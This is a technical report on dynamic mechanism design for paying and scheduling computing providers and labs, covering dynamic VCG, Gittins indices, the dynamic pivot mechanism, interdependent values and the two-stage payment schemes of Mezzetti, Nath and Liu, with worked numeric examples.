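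Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy in this mechanism, even though values are private. *Efficiency and Redistribution in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Cavallo, 2008) explains that one party's lie can lead to an action that rules out good outcomes later. Another party may then gain by telling a second lie that cancels the first. For example, if one driver falsely claims to be in the north of the city, the dispatcher may leave the next hour's northern fares to him. A second driver who knows about the lie and is paid for the whole fleet's fares may want to claim that he is heading north too.

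The mechanism is also expensive. In the example, the dispatcher pays 40 + 30 + 50 = 120 for fares of 60. With n parties, the expected cost is n − 1 times total welfare, so a fleet of 100 drivers would need a subsidy of 99 times its fares.

### A fixed charge that balances only on average

Sequential-VCG recovers this money by charging each party in every period. At the start, when the dispatcher knows everyone's state, it computes the others' expected discounted value under the efficient plan. It then charges party i a fraction 1 − δ of that amount per period. If the other drivers' expected discounted total is 400 and δ is 0.9, the charge is 40 per period, which also adds up to a discounted total of 400.

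The driver's later reports cannot change this charge, so honesty is still his best choice. On average, the charge cancels the payment he receives for the others' fares, so he expects to keep what he earns himself and the dispatcher expects to break even.

Fares may not turn out as expected. Cavallo and colleagues describe two parties, the second of which earns 0.4 in every period. The first is about to learn whether it will earn 1 or 0 in every later period, with equal chances, so the second party's charge is 0.5 per period.

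| What happens to party 1 | Party 2's own earnings | Payment for party 1's earnings | Charge | Party 2's payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 1 per period | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Earns 0 per period | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The average is 0.4, so party 2 is willing to join. But if party 1 is unlucky, party 2 loses 0.1 every period from then on. It still can't gain by lying, but it would like to quit, and if parties leave after bad luck, the mechanism's payments will not balance even on average.

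Updating the charge once party 1's luck is known would generally undermine honesty, because a party whose reports affect what happens to the others could steer them into a poor state to reduce its own charge. The scheduler can safely update the charge only if it learns the states in a way that doesn't depend on past reports. For example, if every cab starts from the same depot each morning, the dispatcher can set a new charge each day, and drivers will be willing to sign up again.

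### The Gittins index: choosing one job at a time

Both mechanisms need the efficient plan, which soon takes too long to compute as parties are added. Computing it is much faster when a single server runs one job at a time and the waiting jobs don't change. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that the scheduler can then compute a number for each job separately, now called the Gittins index, and always run the job with the highest index.

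Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one. Suppose the scheduler could either run a job or collect a fixed amount λ in each period, and could switch permanently to the fixed amount whenever it liked. The index is the λ at which it doesn't mind whether it runs the job now or switches at once. With discounting, this equals

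index = max over stopping rules of E[ discounted value until stopping ] / E[ discounted time until stopping ]

where each period of running time counts as 1, δ, δ² and so on.

For example, suppose a steady job yields 6 in every period that it runs. An experimental job yields 4 the first time it runs, and after that either 10 every time or nothing, with equal probability. The best stopping rule for the experimental job is to run it once and continue only if it succeeds. At δ = 0.9, the expected discounted value is 4 + 0.5 × 90 = 49, and the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. The index is 49 / 5.5, or about 8.9, compared with 6 for the steady job. The scheduler should therefore try the experimental job first, although it yields less in the first period and an average of only 5 afterwards. If it fails, its index drops to zero and the scheduler switches to the steady job. This plan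 has an expected discounted value of 76, compared with 60 for running only the steady job.

The same method can minimise the jobs' total completion time without discounting. If running times are known, the scheduler runs the job with the least time remaining. If they are uncertain, it runs the job with the fewest expected hours per completion, using the best deadline for each job. Suppose one job takes 4 hours and another takes either 1 hour or 10, with equal chances. Running the uncertain job for one hour finishes it half the time, an average of 2 hours per completion, so the scheduler should try it first. If it isn't finished after an hour, it needs 9 more, so the 4-hour job should go next.

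Because each index depends only on its own job, the work of computing indices grows in proportion to the number of jobs. Ten jobs with three states each have 59,049 joint states, but the scheduler needs only 30 indices. It must also find the total values used in the payments, which Cavallo and colleagues estimate by simulating the efficient plan from the known starting state. One run is enough to preserve honesty, because the estimate is right on average and the party cannot influence it. More runs make the charges vary less.

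The index rule no longer guarantees the best plan if waiting changes a job or a machine, so the guarantee doesn't cover providers that recover while they rest, such as provider A in the running example. Scully and Terenin report that the rule can also fail if new jobs arrive in an arbitrary pattern, but that it still minimises average delay if they arrive at random at a constant rate. In harder problems, the index often gives good results without being optimal.

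### The dynamic pivot mechanism

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) describes a better payment, which keeps parties honest without making any of them want to leave after bad luck. The payment gives each party its marginal contribution in every state, not only at the start.

Let W₋ᵢ(s) be the highest welfare that the others can expect from state s onwards without party i. Party i's marginal contribution is then

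Mᵢ(s) = W(s) − W₋ᵢ(s)

This covers the whole future, so the next step is to find how much of it belongs to the current period. That part, the flow contribution mᵢ, is today's marginal contribution minus the discounted marginal contribution that the party can expect from tomorrow on:

mᵢ(s) = Mᵢ(s) − δ · E[ Mᵢ(s′) ]

Let a* be the efficient assignment for today. Since W(s) equals today's total value plus δ · E[ W(s′) ], the terms for total future welfare cancel:

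mᵢ(s) = Σ_j v_j(a*, s_j) + δ · E[ W₋ᵢ(s′) | a* ] − W₋ᵢ(s)

Party i already gets its own value, vᵢ, from the assignment. The payment supplies the rest of its flow contribution:

pᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} v_j(a*, s_j) + δ · E[ W₋ᵢ(s′) | a* ] − W₋ᵢ(s)

The first term is what the others get today, and the second is the most they could get from tomorrow on if party i left then. The last term is the most they could get from today on if party i were already gone. The payment is therefore the effect on everyone else of party i staying one more period. With only one period, the second term is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary VCG payment.

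To check that honesty is best, suppose party i's report leads to an assignment a, and that it is honest from tomorrow on. Its payoff is its value today, plus the payment, plus its discounted marginal contribution from tomorrow. The terms for the others' future without it cancel, which leaves

Σ_j v_j(a, s_j) + δ · E[ W(s′) | a ] − W₋ᵢ(s)

Party i's report has no effect on the last term. The first two terms together equal total welfare under assignment a, and an honest report leads to the assignment that maximises it. The mechanism is therefore truthful within each period. An honest party's expected payoff is Mᵢ(s) in every state, so it never wants to leave as long as its presence doesn't reduce what everyone can achieve.

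In the two-party example, party 2 doesn't affect what party 1 earns, so party 2's payment is zero. Party 2 keeps its 0.4 per period whether or not party 1 is lucky. The scheduler doesn't need to commit to a long-term contract, because the payment depends only on today's reports and the scheduler will still have reason to follow the efficient plan tomorrow.

When parties compete for a shared server, no party receives a positive payment, so the scheduler never runs a deficit. A party's absence can't make the others worse off, because they could always leave its slots empty. Providers are different because nobody can use their machines if they leave. Suppose the scheduler needs one task done in each of two periods. Provider C's cost is 3 in the first period. In the second, it is 4 if C has just worked and 1 if C has rested. Provider D's cost is always 4. Using C first would cost 3 + 0.9 × 4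 = 6.6, while using D first and C second would cost 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9.

One-round VCG would pay D only 3 for the first task, the amount C would have charged. D would lose 1, so it would exaggerate its cost to avoid the job. The dynamic payment also counts the benefit of letting C rest. Without D, C would do both tasks at a cost of 6.6. If D does today's task, C's only cost is 0.9 for tomorrow's, so D receives 6.6 − 0.9 = 5.7. This is also the highest cost D could report and still get the first task. C receives nothing while it rests, then 4 for the second task.

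### Three jobs on one server

The payment is simple on a single server where waiting jobs don't change. Running party i's job today delays everyone else's plan by one period, which reduces the value they get from W₋ᵢ(s) to δ · W₋ᵢ(s). Party i pays the difference, (1 − δ) · W₋ᵢ(s), and parties whose jobs are waiting pay nothing.

In the example with jobs worth 10, 6 and 2, the other two labs would get 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8 if the first lab weren't there. The first lab delays their jobs by one period, which lowers that value by a tenth, so it pays 0.78. The second lab delays only the job worth 2, so it pays 0.2 when its job runs. The third lab pays nothing because it delays nobody.

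| Worth of the job | Period in which it runs | Charge | Payoff in that period | Payoff discounted to the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 9.22 | 9.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.20 | 5.80 | 5.22 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.62 |

Running the first lab's job delays each of the other two jobs by one period. The second job's value falls by 0.6. The third job runs in the third period instead of the second, and its value falls by 0.18. The right charge for the first lab is the sum of these losses, 0.78. A charge of 6 would be right if the server could run only one job ever, because the first lab would then deprive the second of the whole 6.

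The first lab no longer gains by waiting. If it understated its value to run last, its payoff would be 8.1 instead of 9.22. If the second lab claimed a value of 11 to go first, it would pay 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.18, and its payoff would be 4.82, less than the 5.22 it gets by being honest.

The charge can also exceed what a party gains today. In the earlier example, the steady job yields 6 per period and the experimental job yields 4 the first time. The efficient plan runs the experimental job, and its owner pays 0.1 × 60 = 6. She accepts a loss of 2 in the first period for an even chance of a profit of 4 in every later period, and her expected payoff is 16 overall. With three or more parties, the charge may be higher than any rival's current value. If a third job yielding 12 per period joined these two, its owner would pay 0.1 × 76 = 7.6, because the others would lose the option to try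 the experimental job and fall back on the steady one. Bergemann and Välimäki point out that this option is worth more than either job alone.

### When an ordinary auction gives the wrong result

Labs may prefer bidding to reporting their values. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *Supplement to “The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism”*, show that an ascending auction in each period works if every bidder has one task and thinks ahead. In the three-job example, the last lab eventually gets the server for free. It will pay at most 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 to run one period sooner, so this is the price of the second slot. If the second lab loses the first auction, it can expect a payoff of 5.8 in the next period, worth 5.22 now, so it will bid up to 6 − 5.22 = 0.78 to go first. The first lab wins at that price, and all three labs pay the same as they would under the dynamic pivot mechanism.

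The auction can fail if one bidder has several jobs. Suppose lab 1 has an endless supply of jobs worth 10 each and lab 2 has a single job worth 6. The server should always run lab 1's jobs, which gives a welfare of 10 / 0.1 = 100. Running lab 2's job first would give 6 + 90 = 96.

If lab 2 expects never to win, it will bid up to 6 in every period. Lab 1 would then have to pay 6 each time, and its total payoff would be 4 / 0.1 = 40. If lab 1 lets lab 2 win once, it removes its only competitor and gets all the later slots for free, which is worth 90. Outbidding lab 2 in every period is worthwhile for lab 1 only if its jobs are worth at least 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 each, although giving lab 1 every slot is efficient whenever its jobs are worth more than 6.

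The auction charges lab 1 6 every period for keeping the same job waiting. The dynamic pivot mechanism charges it 0.6 per period, the loss from delaying that job one more period. Lab 1's payoff is then 9.4 / 0.1 = 94, more than the 90 it would get by standing aside. Designers who use auctions with long-lived bidders therefore need to check whether any bidder gains by letting a rival finish and leave.

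### What makes the payments unique

A scheduler could move payments between periods without changing a party's total payoff. For example, it could charge the first lab 0.5 when its job runs and the remaining 0.28 one period later, with interest. The lab would have no further use for the server by then, so it might not pay the remainder.

Bergemann and Välimäki therefore add a condition called efficient exit, under which a party neither pays nor receives money once it can no longer affect any assignment. They prove that the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that satisfies this condition, is truthful within each period and makes participation voluntary in every state.

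The theorem also requires a wide range of possible states. It must be possible for a party to value nothing from now on, or to want only one particular assignment today, at any positive value, and nothing afterwards. Parties that want something only today rule out other payment schedules. If a long-lived party paid too little today and made up for it later, a short-lived party could imitate its report, pay the low charge and leave. If the long-lived party paid too much at first, for example by posting a bond, the scheduler would have to undercharge it later, and a short-lived party could exploit the later undercharge.

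If efficient exit is not required, many other payment rules are also truthful. Cavallo proves that in every efficient mechanism that is truthful within each period, payments have the same basic form as Groves payments: a party's expected future payments equal the others' expected future value minus an amount that the party's reports cannot change. Among such mechanisms with voluntary participation in every state, the dynamic pivot mechanism collects the most money from the parties. This suits a scheduler that wants revenue but is a drawback for labs that only want to share a server well. The mechanism in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) balances the budget instead, but has weaker guarantees.

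### When the assumptions fail

To choose the plan and calculate the payments, the scheduler needs a model of how states change, which gives the probabilities of future states. Parkes and colleagues note that each party can report its own model at the start and has no reason to lie about it, so the scheduler doesn't have to know the model in advance. If nobody knows the model, the scheduler has to learn it along the way.

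A wrong model can make lying profitable. Suppose provider C's cost is always 3, whether it has worked or rested, but the scheduler's model predicts a cost of 1 after a rest. If C is honest, it sits out the first period and makes a profit of 1 in the second, which is worth 0.9 today. If it claims at the start that its cost is already 1, the scheduler gives it the first task and pays it 4. C then reports honestly in the second period and gets that task for 4 as well. Its profit rises to 1.9, and the total cost falls from 6.7 to 5.7. Here the lie corrects the scheduler's mistake, but several such lies at once may not correct it.

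An approximate plan causes the same difficulty even if the model is right, just as it does in a single round. Parkes and colleagues regard this as a serious practical obstacle because finding the exact plan is infeasible in many applications. They expect designers will have to settle for only approximately truthful mechanisms.

**Independent states.** The proof also fails if party i's report changes the scheduler's forecast of other parties' states. Suppose lab 1 has a job worth 3 that must run today. Lab 2 has a job worth 4 that can wait until tomorrow only if a conference extends its deadline. Only lab 1 has heard that there will be no extension. The server should run lab 2's job today, for a welfare of 4.

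If lab 1 claims there will be an extension, the scheduler expects to run both jobs. It runs lab 1's job first and charges lab 1 only 0.4 for the expected delay. Lab 1 gains 2.6, lab 2's job misses its deadline, and welfare falls to 3. The dynamic pivot mechanism fails because it bases the charge on a forecast that lab 1 could influence.

Sequential-Groves payments would keep lab 1 honest, because they depend on the value that lab 2 reports when its job runs. Lab 1 would get 4 by telling the truth and 3 by lying. In their 2017 survey, Bergemann and Välimäki confirm that paying every party the whole surplus still works when states are correlated. But the scheduler would again have to pay n − 1 times total welfare.

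**A common discount factor.** Suppose the lab with the job worth 6 discounts at 0.5 because its funding is about to run out, while the scheduler assumes 0.9 for everyone. If the lab is honest, it runs second and gets 5.8 a period later, which is worth only 2.9 to it today. If it claims a value of 11, it goes first, pays 1.18 and gets 4.82, so it does better by lying. The resulting order is worse if the scheduler is right to discount every job at 0.9, but better if it should count the lab's real impatience.

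Efficiency is also hard to define when parties have different discount factors. A patient party with a discount factor of 0.9 could lend 1 today to an impatient party with a discount factor of 0.5, in return for 1.5 tomorrow. In today's terms, the lender would gain 0.35 and the borrower 0.25, even though neither had done any task. A loan twice as large would double both gains. Bergemann and Välimäki assume a common discount factor to exclude such gains, so that welfare depends only on who does which task and when.

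## When a task's worth depends on the provider's state

The payments in the last three sections rely on private values. In the running example, however, the task's worth to the owner depends on the free capacity of the provider that does it, which only that provider knows. This is enough to make VCG payments reward a false report, even in a single round.

### How exaggeration pays under VCG

As before, A has q = 0.8 and B has q = 0.5, so A should do the task, which yields a surplus of 5. If both report honestly, VCG pays A the owner's value of 8 minus the surplus of 3 that the owner and B could achieve without A. A receives 5, spends 3 and gains 2.

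Now suppose B claims q = 1 and wins the task, as it did under the flat fee. The scheduler calculates that the owner will get 10 and that she and A could have had 5 without B, so B receives 10 − 5 = 5. The work costs B 2, so B gains 3, while welfare again falls from 5 to 3.

When values are private, a party's report affects its payment only by changing the assignment. B's report also changes its payment directly, because the scheduler uses it to estimate the owner's value. Even A can profit from this by claiming q = 1. It gets the same task as before but receives 10 − 3 = 7, so its gain doubles to 4.

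No other payment rule solves the problem in this example if the scheduler sets payments when it assigns the task. Suppose A honestly reports 0.8. B should then get the task if q = 1 but not if q = 0.5. At q = 1 the task costs B 4, so B will report honestly only if getting the task pays at least 4 more than not getting it. At q = 0.5 the task costs B 2, so B will report honestly only if getting it pays at most 2 more. No payment meets both conditions. The task should go to the provider with more free capacity, but that provider has the higher cost, so a payment that attracts it is even more attractive to a provider with less free capacity.

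### The impossibility results

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proved that such conflicts are normal when each state consists of two or more numbers. In their model, the parties' states are independent of one another, and the scheduler decides the assignment and the payments together. Honesty has to be best only on average over the others' states, and the budget doesn't have to balance. Even so, an efficient and truthful mechanism for such states exists only in special cases, such as private values.

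In a 2000 draft of the paper, Jehiel and Moldovanu use a case in which only one party has private information to explain the difficulty. The same reasoning applies to a provider that can take one of two jobs. Job 1 needs processors and job 2 needs memory. Only the provider knows what share of its processors, x, and what share of its memory, y, is free. Job 1 is worth 10x to its owner and costs the provider 5 − 2x. Job 2 is worth 8y and costs 5 − 4y. The surpluses are 12x − 5 and 12y − 5, so the provider should do job 1 if x is larger and job 2 if y is larger.

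When x and y are equal, a tiny change in either should decide which job is chosen, so the payments must leave the provider indifferent between the jobs. If both shares are 0.5, job 1 costs the provider 4 and job 2 costs it 3, so job 1 has to pay 1 more. If both are 1, the costs are 3 and 1, so job 1 has to pay 2 more. The scheduler can't use both differences, because the provider would report whichever numbers brought the higher payment for the same job.

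If each party's state is a single number, an efficient and truthful mechanism may exist. Jehiel and Moldovanu's condition requires two rankings of the possible assignments to agree. One ranks them by how much a rise in a party's state adds to that party's own value, and the other by how much it adds to everyone's total value. The rankings disagree in the running example because more free capacity raises the total surplus from using a provider but also raises that provider's cost.

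Suppose instead that the task costs less to do when more capacity is free, with costs of 4, 3 and 2 at q = 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If A reports 0.8, the scheduler can offer B a payment of 3, which is the cost at the capacity B has to beat. B then gains 1 by doing the task if its q is 1 but would lose 1 if its q is 0.5, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

Threshold payments of this kind also work for owners. Suppose two labs want the same server slot. Each has a private estimate of how useful the slot is, and its value for the slot is its own estimate plus half of the other lab's. If the estimates are 8 and 6, the values are 11 and 10, and lab 1 should win. Ordinary VCG would charge lab 1 lab 2's value of 10, but that value includes half of lab 1's own estimate, so lab 1 could lower its price to 9.5 by reporting 7. The scheduler should instead find the lowest estimate with which lab 1 would still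 win, which is 6, and charge lab 1's value at that estimate, 6 + 3 = 9, which lab 1 can't affect.

Constantin and Parkes (2009), in *On Revenue-Optimal Dynamic Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values*, use threshold payments when bidders for a single item arrive and leave at different times. They assume that a bidder's estimate affects its own value more than it affects its closest rival's. They warn that setting each bidder's threshold separately isn't enough, because a bidder might misreport to stop an earlier one from winning, so that the item is available when its own turn comes. In a supplement to a later paper, Liu gives conditions under which threshold payments also work when states change from period to period.

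In 2006, Jehiel, Moldovanu and two co-authors proved an even broader impossibility result for states made up of several numbers. They required honesty to be each party's best choice whatever the others' states are, provided the others are honest, but they didn't require efficiency. According to Nath and colleagues' summary, in almost every setting with interdependent values, the only deterministic assignment rules that meet this requirement are constant, which means they give the same assignment whatever the parties report, such as always using A.

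Even a successful extension of VCG to interdependent values can be less reliable than the original because, as Chung and Ely (2019) note, such extensions also have inefficient equilibria.

### Paying after the task

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, found a way around these results, which implicitly assume that parties can't observe what they gain from an assignment in time for the payments to depend on it. But once a task has run, its owner usually knows what it was worth to her.

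In Mezzetti's mechanism, each party therefore reports twice. The parties first report their states, and the scheduler picks the efficient assignment. After the work is done, each party reports the value or cost it actually experienced. The scheduler then calculates VCG payments from these later reports instead of its forecast of the others' values.

If B claims q = 1 and gets the task, the owner reports a value of 5. B then receives 5 − 5 = 0 for work that costs it 2. If both providers are honest, A receives 8 − 3 = 5 and gains 2, as under ordinary VCG.

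| | Payment at assignment | Payment after the task |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain if both are honest | 2 | 2 |
| A's gain if it claims q = 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B's gain if it claims q = 1 | 3 | −2 |

As with Groves payments, a provider's payoff is total welfare minus an amount its report can't change. The total now includes the values the parties actually experience, so the provider can't raise it by exaggerating. Multi-dimensional states cause no difficulty either, because the payment for each assignment now depends on what the provider actually delivers.

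This holds only while the others are honest. If B claims q = 1, the scheduler calculates that the owner and B could achieve 6 without A, but they actually achieve only 3. The formula then makes A pay 3, although A reported honestly and did no work. A would do better to claim q = 1 as well, because it would lose only 1 if it won the coin toss. The mechanism is therefore truthful within each period but not in dominant strategies. With a single task, the scheduler could safely waive the charge for idle providers, since it is zero when everyone is honest and values are as predicted.

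### The same method over many periods

In 2011, Nath and colleagues combined Mezzetti's two reports with the dynamic pivot mechanism. In every period, the parties report their states and the scheduler assigns the tasks according to the efficient plan. The parties then observe and report their values, and the scheduler pays each of them

pᵢ = Σ_{j≠i} v̂ⱼ + δ · E[ W₋ᵢ(s′) | a*, r ] − W₋ᵢ(r)

Here v̂ⱼ is the value party j reports after the task, r is the list of reported states, and W₋ᵢ is the most the others can achieve without party i. Only the first term differs from the dynamic pivot payment, which would use the scheduler's forecast of the others' values instead.

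The proof begins with the second report. Party i's own v̂ᵢ doesn't appear in its payment, so the party can't gain by misreporting it. Nath and colleagues assume that a party lies only if it strictly gains from lying, so all the second reports are honest.

A false state report from party i can't distort the two terms that contain W₋ᵢ. Both terms describe a market without party i, where its state affects nobody's value. Its state also gives the scheduler no information about how the others' states will change. The forecast in the second term is therefore correct for any assignment the scheduler chooses.

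The rest of the proof follows the one for the dynamic pivot mechanism. If party i's report leads to assignment a, its expected payoff is

Σⱼ vⱼ(a, s) + δ · E[ W(s′) | a, s ] − W₋ᵢ(s)

Every value in this expression uses the true states s, so party i again does best by reporting honestly, and it then receives its marginal contribution. That contribution is never negative here because the scheduler can always leave a party idle. With dynamic pivot payments, the first term would contain the others' values at the reported states, and party i could inflate it.

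### Two periods with A and B

Suppose one task arrives in each of two periods and δ = 0.9. A again starts at 0.8 and B at 0.5, but now both providers recover. A provider drops to 0.5 after doing a task and rises to 1 after a rest. If A does the first task, B will be at full capacity for the second, and welfare is 5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4. If B does it, welfare is 3 + 0.9 × 6 = 8.4.

Without A, B would do both tasks, for a welfare of 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. Without B, A would do both, for 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7. The providers' marginal contributions are therefore 10.4 − 5.7 = 4.7 for A and 10.4 − 7.7 = 2.7 for B.

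The payments produce these gains. In the first period, A receives the owner's value of 8, plus 0.9 × 6 for what she and B can achieve in the second period, minus 5.7, for a total of 7.7. A one-round payment would have been 5. The extra 2.7 rewards A for letting B rest, which raises the surplus B's work creates in the second period from 3 to 6. B receives nothing while it rests, then 10 − 3 = 7 for the second task.

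| | Gain in period 1 | Gain in period 2 | Total in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 8 − 3 = 5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10.4 |
| A | 7.7 − 3 = 4.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| B | 0 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 2.7 |

The gains add up to more than the welfare of 10.4, and the scheduler has to cover the difference.

If B claims q = 1 at the start, the scheduler uses it first. The owner reports a value of only 5, so B receives 5 + 5.4 − 7.7 = 2.7 and gains 0.7 after its cost of 2. A does the second task and B earns nothing more. The lie lowers B's total gain by 2, from 2.7 to 0.7, and welfare falls by the same amount. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, B would have received 7.7 and gained 5.7.

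### What the 2011 mechanism assumes

Like the dynamic pivot mechanism, this one requires a correct model of how states change, a common discount factor and states that change independently. It also requires that an absent party's state not affect the others. This last condition fails if, for example, B's other jobs slow down the network that A uses. The scheduler would then need B's report to work out what A could achieve without B's help, so B could change its own payment by misreporting its load.

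Values may also depend on chance events, such as a power cut. The scheduler must know the probabilities, and each party must observe its own value exactly. An honest provider then bears some of the risk. Suppose that A's work at q = 0.8 is worth 10 to the owner with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, an average of 8. In a single round, A receives 10 − 3 = 7 after a success and owes 3 after a failure. After subtracting its cost of 3, A gains 4 or loses 6. It gains 2 on average, but the guarantee that an honest party never expects to lose holds only before A knows how the work turned out.

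The scheduler must compute the efficient plan for the whole market and another with each party left out in turn, or four plans in the example. The dynamic pivot mechanism requires the same plans, so waiting for the second reports adds delay but little computation.

### Why the owner might not report the result honestly

The weakest part of the two-stage mechanisms is the second report. After A finishes the task, the owner's report determines what A receives but not what the owner pays, so she does equally well whether or not she tells the truth.

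The mechanism depends on this report. If the owner doesn't check the result and just confirms the value that the scheduler expected, B's payment after claiming q = 1 is again 10 − 5 = 5, so the second stage changes nothing and B gains 3 by lying. Liu (2018), in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms in environments with interdependent valuations*, similarly criticizes Mezzetti's mechanism, arguing that parties would rather walk away than report a value if reporting takes any effort.

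Side payments are also a danger, because each extra unit of value that the owner reports brings the provider one more unit of money and costs the owner nothing. B could claim q = 1 and offer the owner 1 to report a value of 10. B would then receive 5, spend 2 on the work and 1 on the bribe, and gain 2.

### A fine for inconsistent reports

In 2015, Nath and colleagues proposed MATRIX, a mechanism that gives each party a strict reason to report its value honestly. It subtracts a fine from the 2011 payment:

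(v̂ᵢ − vᵢ(a*, r))²

The fine is the square of the difference between the value a party reports after the task and the value that the reported states imply. If A honestly reports 0.8, the implied value for the owner is 8. The owner pays no fine if she reports 8, a fine of 1 if she reports 9, and a fine of 4 if she reports 10. As long as everyone reports their state honestly, she avoids a fine only by reporting her actual value.

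This gives her a reason to check the result, and it makes large bribes unprofitable. If she reported 10, A would gain 2, which isn't enough to cover her fine of 4. Small bribes can still work, because if she reports 8.5, A gains 0.5 and her fine is only 0.25.

The owner can avoid the fine by reporting a value consistent with the first reports, even if those were false. Suppose B claims q = 1, gets the task and delivers a value of 5. If the owner honestly reports 5, she pays a fine of (5 − 10)² = 25. If she knows what B claimed, she will report 10 to avoid the fine. B then receives 10 − 5 = 5 and gains 3, the same as under ordinary VCG. A smaller fine doesn't help. If the scheduler divided it by 100, she would still save 0.25 by reporting 10.

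MATRIX therefore requires the scheduler to keep the state reports secret until the second reports are in. The owner, who expects B to have been honest, will then report 5, and B will lose 2. Mezzetti's mechanism doesn't need this secrecy. The owner's report never affects her own payoff, so honesty remains an equilibrium even if everyone can see the first reports, although she still gains nothing by being honest.

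Secrecy may be hard to maintain in a computing market. Customers often choose machines by their advertised capacity, and B could show the owner a copy of its report. If B misreports despite the secrecy, perhaps because of a faulty monitoring tool, the honest owner has to pay the fine of 25.

MATRIX also leaves out chance, and adding it would weaken the incentive. Suppose again that A's work is worth 10 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise. The reported states imply an average of 8, so the owner would be fined 4 for honestly reporting a success and 64 for honestly reporting a failure, or 16 on average. She would do better to report her best guess of the scheduler's forecast, and her report would then no longer show whether the work had succeeded.

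### Using later reports as evidence

Liu avoids the second report by making payments depend on the history of reports. Other parties' reports in the next period serve as evidence of whether a party was honest in this one.

In his example, two oil firms compete for drilling licences in neighbouring areas, first for area 1 and then for area 2. The first firm knows how much oil is in area 1, and the second will learn how much is in area 2. The two amounts are equal three times out of four. As in the running example, no payment made at the first auction can produce the efficient assignment. But the second firm's later report is evidence about area 1, and that firm's own payments give it a reason to report honestly, so the auctioneer can wait for the report before settling with the first firm.

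The method also works for A and B if their states are related over time. Suppose they share a data centre, so that a quiet day for B makes a quiet next day for A more likely. B has either q = 1 or q = 0.5 today. The probability that A will have plenty of free capacity tomorrow is 75% if B has q = 1 and 25% if B has q = 0.5.

If B gets the task, the scheduler waits until A's next report. It pays B 7.5 if A reports plenty of free capacity and charges B 2.5 if A doesn't. Ignoring discounting, B's average payment is

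- 0.75 × 7.5 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 5 if B really has q = 1
- 0.25 × 7.5 − 0.75 × 2.5 = 0 if B has q = 0.5

These averages equal the payments B would receive if the owner reported the result honestly. At q = 1, B's cost is 4 and it gains 1. If B has q = 0.5 and lies to get the task, it loses 2. The owner doesn't have to report anything after the task, and A's report about its own capacity doesn't affect what A receives for today.

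Liu proves that such payments exist under general conditions. In the main version of his theorem, each of a party's possible states must lead to a forecast of the others' next states that is not a weighted average of the forecasts from its other states. This must hold whatever the others know today. For example, if B could also have q = 0.8 and A reported only "plenty" or "little", the forecast for one of B's states would always be a weighted average of the other two, so the scheduler would need a more detailed report from A.

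By contrast, the mechanisms by Nath and colleagues require each party's state to move independently, in which case A's next report provides no evidence about B. If the states are only weakly connected, Liu's payments have to be large. With probabilities of 55% and 45% instead of 75% and 25%, B would have to receive 27.5 or pay 22.5 to produce the same averages.

A scheduler might instead try to use correlations between reports in the same period. Crémer and McLean showed in 1988 how to do this when parties report only once. Liu shows that repeating their method in every period can fail, because a party may first lie in a way that changes the scheduler's view of the correlation. In a variant of the drilling example, a firm does this to get a more favourable payment schedule, then lies about the oil.

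If the market has a known last period, no later report can be used to check the claims made in that period. Liu solves this by using an assignment that is truthful on its own or by fixing the last assignment in advance. Only the second option works for A and B, so the scheduler might decide at the start that A will do the last task. This can lose some surplus, but only in one period.

Liu calls the results "somewhat unrealistic" and compares them with those of Crémer and McLean. With enough correlation and no last period, the method can make any assignment rule truthful, not only the efficient one. It assumes that everyone knows the exact probabilities, that parties don't mind risk and can pay any amount, and that they never collude or default. In the example, an honest B with q = 1 spends 4 on the task and then owes 2.5 a quarter of the time. A small provider might leave the market instead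 of paying.

### Choosing a payment rule

The choice depends mainly on how capacity affects costs and on who can observe the result.

| Conditions | Suitable payment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each state is one number, and better providers have lower costs | Threshold payment at assignment | Costs may actually rise with quality |
| The scheduler can measure the result | Payment after the task, based on the measurement | The measurement may miss part of the task's worth |
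| Only the owner sees the result, and she has no side deals with providers | Mezzetti for one round, or the 2011 mechanism by Nath and colleagues for several | The owner may not bother to check |
| State reports stay secret, and the states determine the result exactly | MATRIX, by Nath and colleagues | Leaks and bad luck |
| Other parties' later states provide evidence about today's, and parties can afford large payments | History-dependent payments, by Liu | Wrong probabilities and unpaid debts |

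Measurement is the most direct answer to the owner's lack of incentive. If everyone knows that a task is worth 10q, the scheduler can calculate the owner's value itself from a reliable measure of q, such as the number of records the provider processed correctly. Nisan and Ronen's compensation-and-bonus mechanism uses measured running times in a similar way. Measurement works less well when the worth of the result depends on the owner's judgement, as with a design or a medical opinion, because she may be the only one who can tell a value of 5 from a value of 10.

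## Paying providers that may fail, stall or return false results

So far, this report has assumed that every provider finishes the tasks it accepts. But real machines crash, run out of memory or miss deadlines, and a provider usually knows better than the scheduler how often its machines fail. It may also choose how hard to work after accepting a task, or return a made-up result.

Suppose a task is worth 10 to its owner if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Two providers can attempt it:

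| | Cost of attempting | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider C | 1 | 50% | 4 |
| Provider D | 3 | 90% | 6 |

D should do the task. But if the scheduler pays VCG prices in advance, C can claim a 90% chance of success. Its expected surplus then appears to be 8, so it wins and receives 9 − 6 = 3 for work that costs it 1. C gains 2, and expected welfare falls from 6 to 4.

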